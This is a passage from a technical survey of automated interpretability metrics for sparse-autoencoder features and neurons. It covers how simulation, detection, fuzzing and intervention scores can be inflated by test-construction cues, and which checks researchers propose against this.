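Semantic regexes match the better prose method on clarity but are well behind on purity, and the same is true for the other two SAEs in the study. Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose. Their statistical test, which allows a shortfall of 5%, supports this for clarity on all three SAEs, but for detection and responsiveness on only one SAE each. They note that slightly narrow descriptions score better on clarity, so short regexes that miss some activating text could produce these results. The language models that wrote and judged the regexes also sometimes misread the notation,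 which they had learned from a brief definition.

Even the tie on clarity is uncertain, because the generator had different instructions for the two formats. It was told to express a semantic regex's pattern faithfully, but for prose it was told that the concept need not appear explicitly in each text. If a feature activates on one particular word, the prose instruction can lead the generator to write texts without that word, which lowers the score of a correct description.

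Boggust and colleagues also ran a generation test with 24 AI experts, who were given descriptions of GPT-2 features. For each feature, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Semantic regexes matched or beat prose descriptions on 9 of 12 features. For a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m.", everyone given the semantic regex included "p.m.", while one person given the prose description took it to mean any time in the evening. Prose did better for a feature about days of the week in full sentences, because the semantic regex led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

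Near misses can reveal what a description leaves out, which ordinary generated texts can't. Someone writing a near miss for C might well choose "won't stop", which would activate the feature. However, taking the highest of three activations inflates B's score. If a quarter of ordinary "stop" phrases activate the feature, at least one of three will do so 58% of the time.

### Raising clarity without a better description

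The easiest way to raise clarity is to quote a strong trigger. For the running example, "The phrase 'please don't stop'" would score about 0.99, although it covers only a small part of what activates the feature. Similarly, Choi and colleagues described a Llama neuron as activating on names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna". The description had a simulation score of 0.77 and did well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was near zero because the neuron also activates on "is" and on some code. Puri and colleagues found that for the 10% of Choi and colleagues' descriptions with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly above average and purity was lower.

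Lists of triggers can have the same effect. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied features of transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that approximate what a layer computes. Their method finds candidate tokens from the network's weights and keeps only those that activate the feature when run through the model. The resulting lists generally scored higher on clarity and responsiveness than descriptions written from activating text, but lower on purity. Golimblevskaia and colleagues infer that many of the features depend on context that the lists don't capture. Checking that each token activates the feature is almost the same as running the clarity test in advance, though the researchers weren't trying to inflate the score.

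Scores also depend on which texts the generator tends to write. Given "the word stop", a language model might mostly write stock phrases such as "don't stop believing". If 80% of its texts had "don't" or "won't" before "stop", B's clarity would rise from 0.24 to 0.79 with no change to the description. If another generator wrote mostly road signs, B's score would be close to zero. FADE prompts the generator to vary style, length and context, but the texts may still lack variety.

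An explainer could learn to exploit such habits if it trained on the score or used a similar generator to develop its descriptions. *LINE*, for example, generates images from its candidate concepts in much the same way as CoSy, the benchmark that scores its descriptions. This could favor wordings whose generated images happen to activate the neuron.

The control texts can inflate scores too. Singh and colleagues had GPT-3 write the unrelated sentences, and they warn that badly written ones could bias the score. Puri and colleagues use natural sentences instead, partly because a model told to avoid a concept may write about it anyway. But generated and natural texts differ in style, so a unit that responds to short, tidy sentences could get a high clarity score with almost any description. Using texts generated from a shuffled explanation as controls would expose this, because they match the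 test texts in style but not in content.

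## What scores measure besides the explanation

Scores from simulation, detection and fuzzing depend partly on factors other than the explanation, such as how the software marks tokens and which texts it samples. Researchers have measured these influences by scoring without an explanation, by scoring explanations of untrained networks, and by repeatedly scoring the same features under slightly different conditions.

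### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen measured how high a score can get without the explanation. The study's rules use only how the test is constructed: which tokens are marked, where they appear and which sequence they belong to. They don't use the words of the text either.

Much of the data comes from Neuronpedia, which stores the answers from past fuzzing runs. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. A typical run on a GPT-2 feature has 20 activating texts and 5 non-activating ones. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. The rebuilt procedure reproduced the stored order of the texts in all 2,030 runs.

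Non-activating texts have more marked tokens than activating texts (3.6 on average, against 1.9). In an activating text, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In a non-activating text, it marks n tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens per activating text, rounded up. This gives non-activating texts more marks because n includes active tokens below the 30% threshold, which the software doesn't mark in activating texts.

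Suppose the "don't stop" feature activates at 10 on "stop" and at 2 on the next word. Every activating text then has two active tokens but only one mark, and every non-activating text has two marks. Answering "yes" whenever a text has one mark gives the right answer for every text, whichever of the four descriptions is being scored.

Over 1,001 runs on 500 GPT-2 features, counting the marks gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had the explanation scored 0.838. The counting rule requires n, which a scorer wouldn't normally know. A version without n outputs "yes" for any text with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. On 500 new features, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs with Gemma-2-2B features, the rule with n again scored higher than the language models, 0.981 to 0.794, but the lead of the version without n was too small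 to be sure of.

**Centre token.** Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating texts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979. This score is partly inflated because the software resets its random number generator and so repeatedly marks the same positions in non-activating texts. With freshly drawn positions, the expected score is 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models' scores.

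The same cue affects simulation, in which a model predicts the activation on every token. On these texts, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. *Delphi* no longer centres its texts by default, but it marks one fixed position in every non-activating text. Only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978.

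**Sequence order.** Simulation tests usually mix a unit's strongest sequences with random ones. On 400 neurons from the OpenAI project, Chen predicted each sequence's true average activation for all of its tokens. These predictions contain no information about individual tokens, but their correlation with the real activations averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. No real scorer could know the true averages, so 0.288 is an upper limit for any method that predicts the same value for every token in a sequence. But a scorer could approximate the averages from the files, which list the five strongest sequences first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't have access to this order, so it can't have inflated GPT-4's score.

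### Within and between sequences

A simulation score combines two abilities, picking the right sequences and picking the right tokens inside them. Chen separates them with the identity

r = r_w·√(1 − η²)·√(1 − η̂²) + r_b·η·η̂.

Here r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted sequence averages, and r_w is the correlation between what remains after subtracting those averages. Differences between sequences account for a share η² of the variance in the real activations and a share η̂² of the variance in the predictions. Since r_b and η̂ are at most 1, picking the right sequences can contribute at most η.

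How high a description of the topic alone can score depends on the unit. In the balanced sample from the running example, the feature activates on one token in half of the 64-token sequences, so η is about 0.09 and such a description can score very little. If a feature were equally active on every token of every football article and inactive elsewhere, η would be 1, and "text about football" would deserve a perfect score.

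Credit for picking the right sequences is thus legitimate, but a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from it. For example, Jev led GPT-4's simulator by 0.037 on the 400 neurons, but 0.027 of that lead came from differences between sequences and only 0.010 from differences within them. When Chen compared rank correlations, Jev had no lead. The overall correlation is therefore of little use for judging which model is better at finding the right token.

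### Do the cues change the results?

A cue in the data distorts a score only if the scorer uses it. Chen found some evidence that one of two scorers did. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other activating texts from the same run. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Neither model seems to have counted marks.

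The mark cues are also easy to remove. If a non-activating text gets its marks from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length, the marks no longer distinguish the two groups. More generally, no rule based only on marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½(1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. With matched marks, TV is zero in expectation and the bound is 0.5. On the 500 features, the mark-count rule dropped from 0.969 to 0.499 and the centre rule from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran locally, stayed at 0.86, with a change of only 0.001. Its score evidently came from something other than the marks.

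Chen proposes that a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same texts and the score with a shuffled explanation doesn't. Llama scores the same on the original and matched texts, but beats the rule only on the matched ones. Failing Chen's standard therefore means that the data can't establish whether the scorer used the explanation.

To test whether cues change the ranking of features, Chen cut new 64-token windows from web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. The centre-token rule scored 0.003 on these windows. For 49 features, Jev's scores on the new windows had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on Neuronpedia's centred texts. By a criterion fixed in advance, the test didn't show that the cue had reordered the features, so published rankings haven't been shown to be wrong.

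That is limited reassurance, because nobody knows how sensitive the test is. When Chen planted a centre cue in real data, the test never showed harm, even with the cue in every feature. But the cue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect.

The average score did fall, from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the new windows. When Chen varied length and centring separately, texts of 17 tokens scored 0.084 higher than texts of 64, and centring lowered scores by 0.006, so centring does not explain the drop. A researcher can thus raise a simulation score by using shorter test texts, without changing the explanations.

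Scorers trained on such texts are a greater worry. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features when given their explanations. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as much. Fine-tuned simulators like the one Choi and colleagues built learn from similar material, so this comparison matters more for them than for prompted models.

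### What a shuffled explanation can reveal

On the new windows, which had no position cue, shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013. The real explanation scored higher than the shuffled one on 46 of the 49 features. In a detection test on Neuronpedia's texts, shuffling lowered Jev's balanced accuracy from 0.803 to 0.504.

Shuffling also reveals some vague descriptions. In detection with random negatives, description D ("common words in everyday writing") scores 0.60 on the "don't stop" feature. If another feature also responds to ordinary prose, D scores 0.60 on that one too, leaving no gap between its real and shuffled scores. A set of explanations like D would therefore have a respectable average score but almost no gap.

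The control doesn't show that description B ("the word stop") is inexact. B scores 0.98 on its own feature and about 0.50 on an unrelated one, so its gap is 0.48, nearly as large as the exact description's 0.50. A shuffled explanation is usually about something completely different, so B only has to be more accurate than an unrelated explanation. Swapping in the explanation of a similar feature would be a harder test.

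### Networks with random weights

If a high average score showed that researchers had found what a network learned, a network that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

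- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialization, before any training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same representation twice.

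Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features for each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. On the smallest models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between trained and random networks.

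There is a good reply to this result, and they give it themselves. A random network has learned nothing, but its input still has structure. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of mostly zero quantities, the columns of D are their directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε,

which contains the same sparse quantities in new directions. An SAE can recover them just as before. In toy experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser, so they may add structure as well as preserve it. The control fits this account, because it destroys the consistent link between a word and its vector, and its scores collapse.

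On this view, the scores are correct. A feature in a random network may well respond to "stop" wherever it occurs. If so, "the word stop" describes it exactly and should get a perfect score. But the same description also gets a nearly perfect score for the "don't stop" feature if the negatives are random. A test that doesn't separate features for a word from features for a word in context will make trained and random networks look more alike than they are.

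Heap and colleagues found a difference of this kind with a measure that uses no explanation. They calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, as the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. Some features of the trained model combined high entropy with high fuzzing scores, whereas in random networks the features spread over many tokens tended to be the badly explained ones.

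Many of the published descriptions are also poor, even for very simple features. In one random network, a feature activated on the fragment "lat" in all of its strongest examples, but its description began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Another feature activated on "small", but its description covered adjectives of size and any noun whose size is described. The average score over 100 features can be high even when some of them have descriptions like these.

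### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
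- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 200 features per SAE, using up to 15 top-activating sequences for each. It then sorted 50 activating sequences from 50 random ones for each feature. With one common SAE design, accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.87 to 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

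An explanation describes when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues held the encoder fixed, most of the high scores disappeared. It would therefore be too strong to say that random SAEs score as well as trained ones.

The soft-frozen directions aren't very random either. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can take 36% of its squared length from a new direction, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with that direction. Two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any particular feature, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough to be useful.

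The accuracy figures also come from a single training run per SAE and from random negatives. Still, the result undermines a common argument. When the decoder was restricted, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.79, a clear difference in every repetition, but the explanation score barely changed. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

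### Stable averages and unstable rankings

A unit's score can also change when the unit stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures this for about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four kinds of score. The researchers changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts (the corpus), the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the explanation.

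Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's scores across conditions. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and an ICC of 0 means that a score contains no lasting information about the feature. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 are good. The first number in each cell below is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. Purity is the measure of whether a unit's strongest activations fall on text that fits the description.

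| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency, as with simulation and purity scores from different draws. Rewording an explanation barely lowers consistency, except in fuzzing. The low fuzzing values don't necessarily mean noisier scores, because an ICC also falls when features have similar scores. If random noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the ICC is 0.92 when the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, but only 0.31 when the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02.

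Averages hide most of this. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, even though the ICC was only 0.15, because errors in individual scores cancel out in the mean. If each of 250 features has an independent random error of 0.15, the error in their average is only about 0.01. Averaging doesn't make the ranking more reliable, since each feature's position depends on its own error. Two random rankings of 250 features would have 0.4 features in common in their top tens, on average. The overlap between the Pile and C4, which the researchers both treat as general web text, was lower than that. Someone who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study is therefore mostly picking at random.

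Part of the variation may be real, however, because the researchers generated new explanations for each corpus and each draw, and some may have been better than others. One draw might include "won't stop" and lead to description A, while another leads to C ("stop after don't"), and a good test should then give different scores. The explanations from different draws had very similar meanings according to automatic measures, but A and C would also look similar on such measures, even though they score 1 and 0.80 in detection. The ICC for random draws therefore measures the reliability of the whole procedure, including the explainer.

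A change of corpus can also reveal something true about a feature. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before automatic scoring began. A neuron in the language model BERT often seemed to represent a single simple concept, judging by its strongest examples in one dataset, but seemed to represent something else in another. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. Each description could score well on the dataset it came from, just as C would on texts that never contained "won't stop". Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets, and the low ICCs for corpus suggest that the advice still applies.

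These scores are often used to compare types of SAE, but the differences between types are small compared with the effects of the procedure. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variance, in detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap between two types was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation. The same two types differed by 0.01 in fuzzing and 0.10 in purity. These comparisons covered only three types of SAE, which may be about equally easy to explain, so they don't show that the scores would miss a large difference.

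### Recommended checks

The recommendations overlap little, because each set addresses a different fault.

| Check | Proposed by | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score | Chen | Tests whose marks, positions or order give away the answers |
| Give non-activating texts the same pattern of marks as activating ones | Chen | Mark-count and centre-token cues in fuzzing |
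| Cut test texts at random positions | Chen | Centre-token cues in simulation |
| Report the within-sequence part of a correlation | Chen | Scores earned by finding the right texts but not the right tokens |
| Run the same pipeline on a network with random weights | Heap and colleagues | High averages that don't depend on anything the network learned |
| Train SAEs with frozen parts on the same data | Korznikov and colleagues | Claims about a new SAE that a restricted one would also support |
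| Repeat the scoring with several random draws | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | Rankings that wouldn't survive a second attempt |

Chen also recommends including the special token that marks the beginning of a text when recomputing activations. Without it, Chen's recomputed activations for GPT-2 features had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.98 when it was present. A test built on the wrong activations would give even a perfect description a low score.

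For repeated draws, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* suggests two minimum requirements: an ICC of at least 0.5, and at least twice as much overlap between the top features as chance would produce. Averaging several draws can help to meet them. By the standard formula, the average of m draws has a reliability of

m·ICC / (1 + (m − 1)·ICC).

Detection on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.18, so it would need 5 draws to reach a reliability of 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. For simulation, where the ICC was about zero, more draws of this kind wouldn't make individual scores reliable.

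The researchers also propose a minimum reporting checklist: the corpus, the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, the number of random draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist omits the scorer, which the study held fixed but which can change simulation scores considerably. It also omits the choice of non-activating texts, an important item because description B's detection score can be 0.98 or 0.50 depending on that choice.

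## Intervention scoring by changing a feature and reading the output

Apart from FADE's faithfulness measure, the scoring methods described so far mostly test descriptions of what activates a unit. Suppose two features both activate on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but one makes the model more likely to continue with encouragement such as "keep going" and the other has no effect. Description A ("stop after don't or won't") would get the same score for both. To tell the features apart, a researcher has to intervene by changing a feature's activation while the model runs and reading the output.

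### What neurons encode and what they do

Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the OpenAI project's explanations. Their observational test covered 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To test for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To test for misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it.

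Precision and recall were low, and the average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, although all the neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Within that range, a higher simulation score evidently gave no extra assurance that an explanation was accurate.

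They also trained linear classifiers to recognize a concept from several neurons at once. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar explanations, but 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69. A classifier can find a concept in neurons whose explanations are unrelated to it, so finding information about a concept in a neuron is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron for that concept.

The second test, an interchange intervention, checks for use directly. For an explanation about years, it works like this:

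1. Choose a task that the model always gets right and that depends on the concept. Here the prompt is "The year after Y is", and the answer is Y + 1.
2. Run the model with Y = 2000 and record the neuron's activation, z.
3. Run it again with Y = 2023, but replace the neuron's activation with z.
4. Check whether the answer is now 2001 instead of 2024.

If s is the source prompt (2000) and b is the base prompt (2023), the neuron passes when

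τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s)),

where M(s) is the model's ordinary run on s, M_{a←z}(b) is its run on b with neuron a set to z, and τ reads off the answer. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, locations or times, which make up 27% of the OpenAI project's explanations. In each layer they ranked the neurons by the score of the relevant explanation and swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, up to the whole layer. For comparison, they also swapped neurons chosen at random and neurons chosen by how well their activations separated the concept's tokens from other tokens.

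Picking neurons by their explanations worked about as well as picking them at random. Using explanations about numbers worked better than random, but still far worse than ranking neurons by their activations. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted.

Activations contain some information about effects, since the best ranking was based on them. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The ranking had an advantage because it used the test inputs, but it still suggests that much of the problem lay in the explanations and their scores.

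A neuron can also fail this test even if its description is right, because hundreds of other neurons may carry the same information. Features have the same problem. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a language model adopts, found that removing one feature rarely changed the behavior associated with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found three features in a small Qwen model that could each be suppressed without harming its recipes or car-repair instructions. Suppressing all three at once reduced these texts to bare sentence structures filled with placeholders. A null result from removing one feature is therefore weak evidence against its description, and most later tests amplify features instead.

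Another approach is to replace a whole layer's feature activations with predictions made from the features' explanations. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had a language model make these predictions for every feature in one layer, then ran the rest of the network on them. The network's loss rose about as much as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. False alarms are a likely reason. With 131,000 features, a 1% false-alarm rate would switch on about 1,300 wrong features at every token, when perhaps 50 should be active.

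### Measuring how much more probable the explanation becomes

Paulo and colleagues designed their intervention score for output features, whose effects are easy to describe even if their inputs aren't. For example, the "reputation" feature activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next. An explainer can describe its effect in one word, but to describe its inputs, the explainer would have to work out why the model predicts such a word.

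The procedure for each feature has four steps:

1. Sample 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate the feature, with equal numbers from each fifth of its activation range. Cut each passage off at the first activating token. Ten of these prompts are for the explainer and 30 are for scoring.
2. Amplify the feature at the end of each of the ten prompts and record which next tokens gain the most probability. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, summarizes these lists. If "one", "4" and "10" gain the most, for example, it might write "numbers".
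3. Have the model continue each of the other 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
4. Show the scorer each text, followed by a sentence that begins "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". Measure the probability that it completes the sentence with the explanation.

The score is

S = E_x [ E_{i∼G_I(x)} log p(z | i) − E_{g∼G(x)} log p(z | g) ],

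where x is a prompt, z is the explanation, i is a text written with the intervention, g is a text written without it, and G_I and G are the distributions of such texts. If the explanation's probability typically rises from 0.001 to 0.2, the score is log 200, or 5.3. This is the reverse of surprisal scoring, which measures how much an explanation helps a model predict a text.

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to explain, because the model then writes the same thing after every prompt and the explainer only has to name it. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define as

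σ = E_x [ D_KL( p(·|x) ‖ p_I(·|x) ) ].

Here p and p_I are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention. D_KL is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p / p_I), which is zero when the two are identical. For example, raising one word's probability from 1% to 26%, with all others shrinking in proportion, gives a divergence of 0.25, and raising it to 42% gives 0.5. For each feature, a search adjusts the amplification until the average divergence is within 10% of the target.

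At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, explanations of a trained SAE's features scored higher than explanations of features from an SAE with random weights, especially with stronger interventions. This control tests whether pushing activations in an arbitrary direction has an effect that someone can name. The trained SAE's explanations also scored higher than shuffled explanations, which test whether altered text makes every explanation more probable. Scores rose towards the later layers, which are closer to the output, but the effects of the random SAE's features remained uninterpretable even there.

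At the same layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Fuzzing graded descriptions of the features' inputs, while intervention scoring graded separate descriptions of their effects. The correlation therefore suggests that features whose inputs are harder to describe have effects that are slightly easier to describe. It doesn't show that good descriptions of inputs predict effects poorly. There was little correlation in early layers, where nearly all intervention scores were small. There was also little correlation in layer 41, for unclear reasons.

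### Vague descriptions and broken text

Description D ("common words in everyday writing") fits text written with or without the intervention, so it scores about zero. The formula also caps the score of any vague description. Since log p(z | i) can't exceed zero, the score can't exceed the average of −log p(z | g). If the scorer gives the description "words" a probability of 5% after ordinary text, that description can score at most 3.0. A specific phrase with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could score up to 9.2.

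A different kind of generic description can still score well. Suppose amplifying the "don't stop" feature moderately produces encouragement, and amplifying it strongly produces "keep keep keep keep". The probabilities below are invented.

| Description | Probability after ordinary text | After moderate intervention | After strong intervention | Score, moderate | Score, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
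| "encouragement to keep going" | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| A: "stop after don't or won't" | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D: "common words in everyday writing" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | −0.7 |
| "broken, repetitive text" | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0 | 4.6 |

The explanation "broken, repetitive text" scores highest under the strong intervention, although it would fit almost any feature amplified that much. Limiting the strength removes this advantage. Shuffling explanations between features would also expose the problem, because descriptions of damaged output would score just as well on the wrong feature. Explanation A scores low because it describes inputs, while this test measures effects.

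*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of how the strength of an intervention matters. One feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Anyone who tested only the strong intervention might conclude that the feature's role is to make the model write about schools.

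### Descriptions drawn from a feature's effects

If input descriptions often miss effects, an explainer could work from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare the usual method, which uses strongly activating text, with two others:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores: w = W_U · LayerNorm(v), where v is the direction. The explainer sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in w.
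- **TokenChange** runs 32 random prompts with and without amplification and lists the tokens whose scores change the most.

Describing all the feed-forward features of Gemma-2-2B from text that activates them took about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

Each description gets two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the model under study continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four settings of the feature, two raised and two lowered. It does the same for two random features, and a judge then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, a choice that guessing would get right 33% of the time.

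D would do no better than guessing on the output test, because it fits all three sets. A description of broken text would also do no better than guessing, because the researchers steer all the features to the same KL divergences. The multiple-choice test is therefore safer than a comparison with unaltered text, where such a description could score well.

For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream (the main activation vector passed from layer to layer), descriptions from activating text scored 49% on the output test, VocabProj 57% and TokenChange 55%. If the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't help, 49% means that the description helped for about 24% of features, and 57% means about 35%. The advantage of output-based descriptions was smaller or absent in other settings:

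| Evidence given to the explainer | Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward features: input test | Output test | GPT-2, residual stream features: input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| All three together | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |
| Three separate descriptions, joined | 39.1% | 55.5% | 42.4% | 46.9% |

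The margins of error are 2 to 3 points, so on GPT-2 the three single methods described effects about equally well. The evidence is stronger that combining the methods helps. On Gemma-2, the combination improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% in both tests, and in the table it raised input scores by 6 and 16 points.

Some of that gain may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word. Length might also explain why the joined descriptions did so well on Llama's output test, because the judge can choose correctly even if only one of the three parts matches. Neither test would penalize a description for the two parts that don't match.

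Still, the two kinds of evidence together can reveal something that neither would alone. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which suggests that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers read 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% the input and output descriptions were similar, in 23% they described complementary aspects, in 23% the output description was more general, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

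### Better input descriptions and the output test

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same two tests to compare their own explainer's descriptions with descriptions from Neuronpedia, which were based on activating text. Their explainer receives the feature's direction as an activation vector. They trained it to prefer descriptions from which a language model can write text that strongly activates the feature.

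| Explainer | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20: input test | Output test | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15: input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 62.7% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 63.3% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| SAEExplainer | 77.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raised the input scores by 14 points but the output scores by less than 1. Interpreting the activating text better seems to reveal little more about a feature's effects, at least in these layers. SAEExplainer did better on outputs too, possibly because it receives the direction that the feature adds to the model's activations. It scored 6 points higher than GPT-5 on the Llama output test, with a 95% interval from 0 to 12.

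Training on activation had a much smaller effect on the output score than on the input score. In an experiment on Llama, the first round raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. On Gemma, choosing the best of more candidate descriptions during training increased the share of generated sentences that activated the feature, but lowered the output score. He and colleagues think selecting harder for activation narrows the descriptions.

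Depth matters as well. In Gemma-2-9B, between 70% and 90% of the way through the model, SAEExplainer's input score stayed above 80% while its output score kept falling. Paulo and colleagues had found that intervention scores rise in later layers, but their explanations described effects to begin with. A finding by Arad and colleagues helps to reconcile the two results. They gave each feature an input score, the share of its top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it most promotes according to the vocabulary projection. Its output score is the change under amplification in

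(1 − r / |V|) · p,

where r and p are the rank and probability of the best-ranked promoted token and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features had high values of both.

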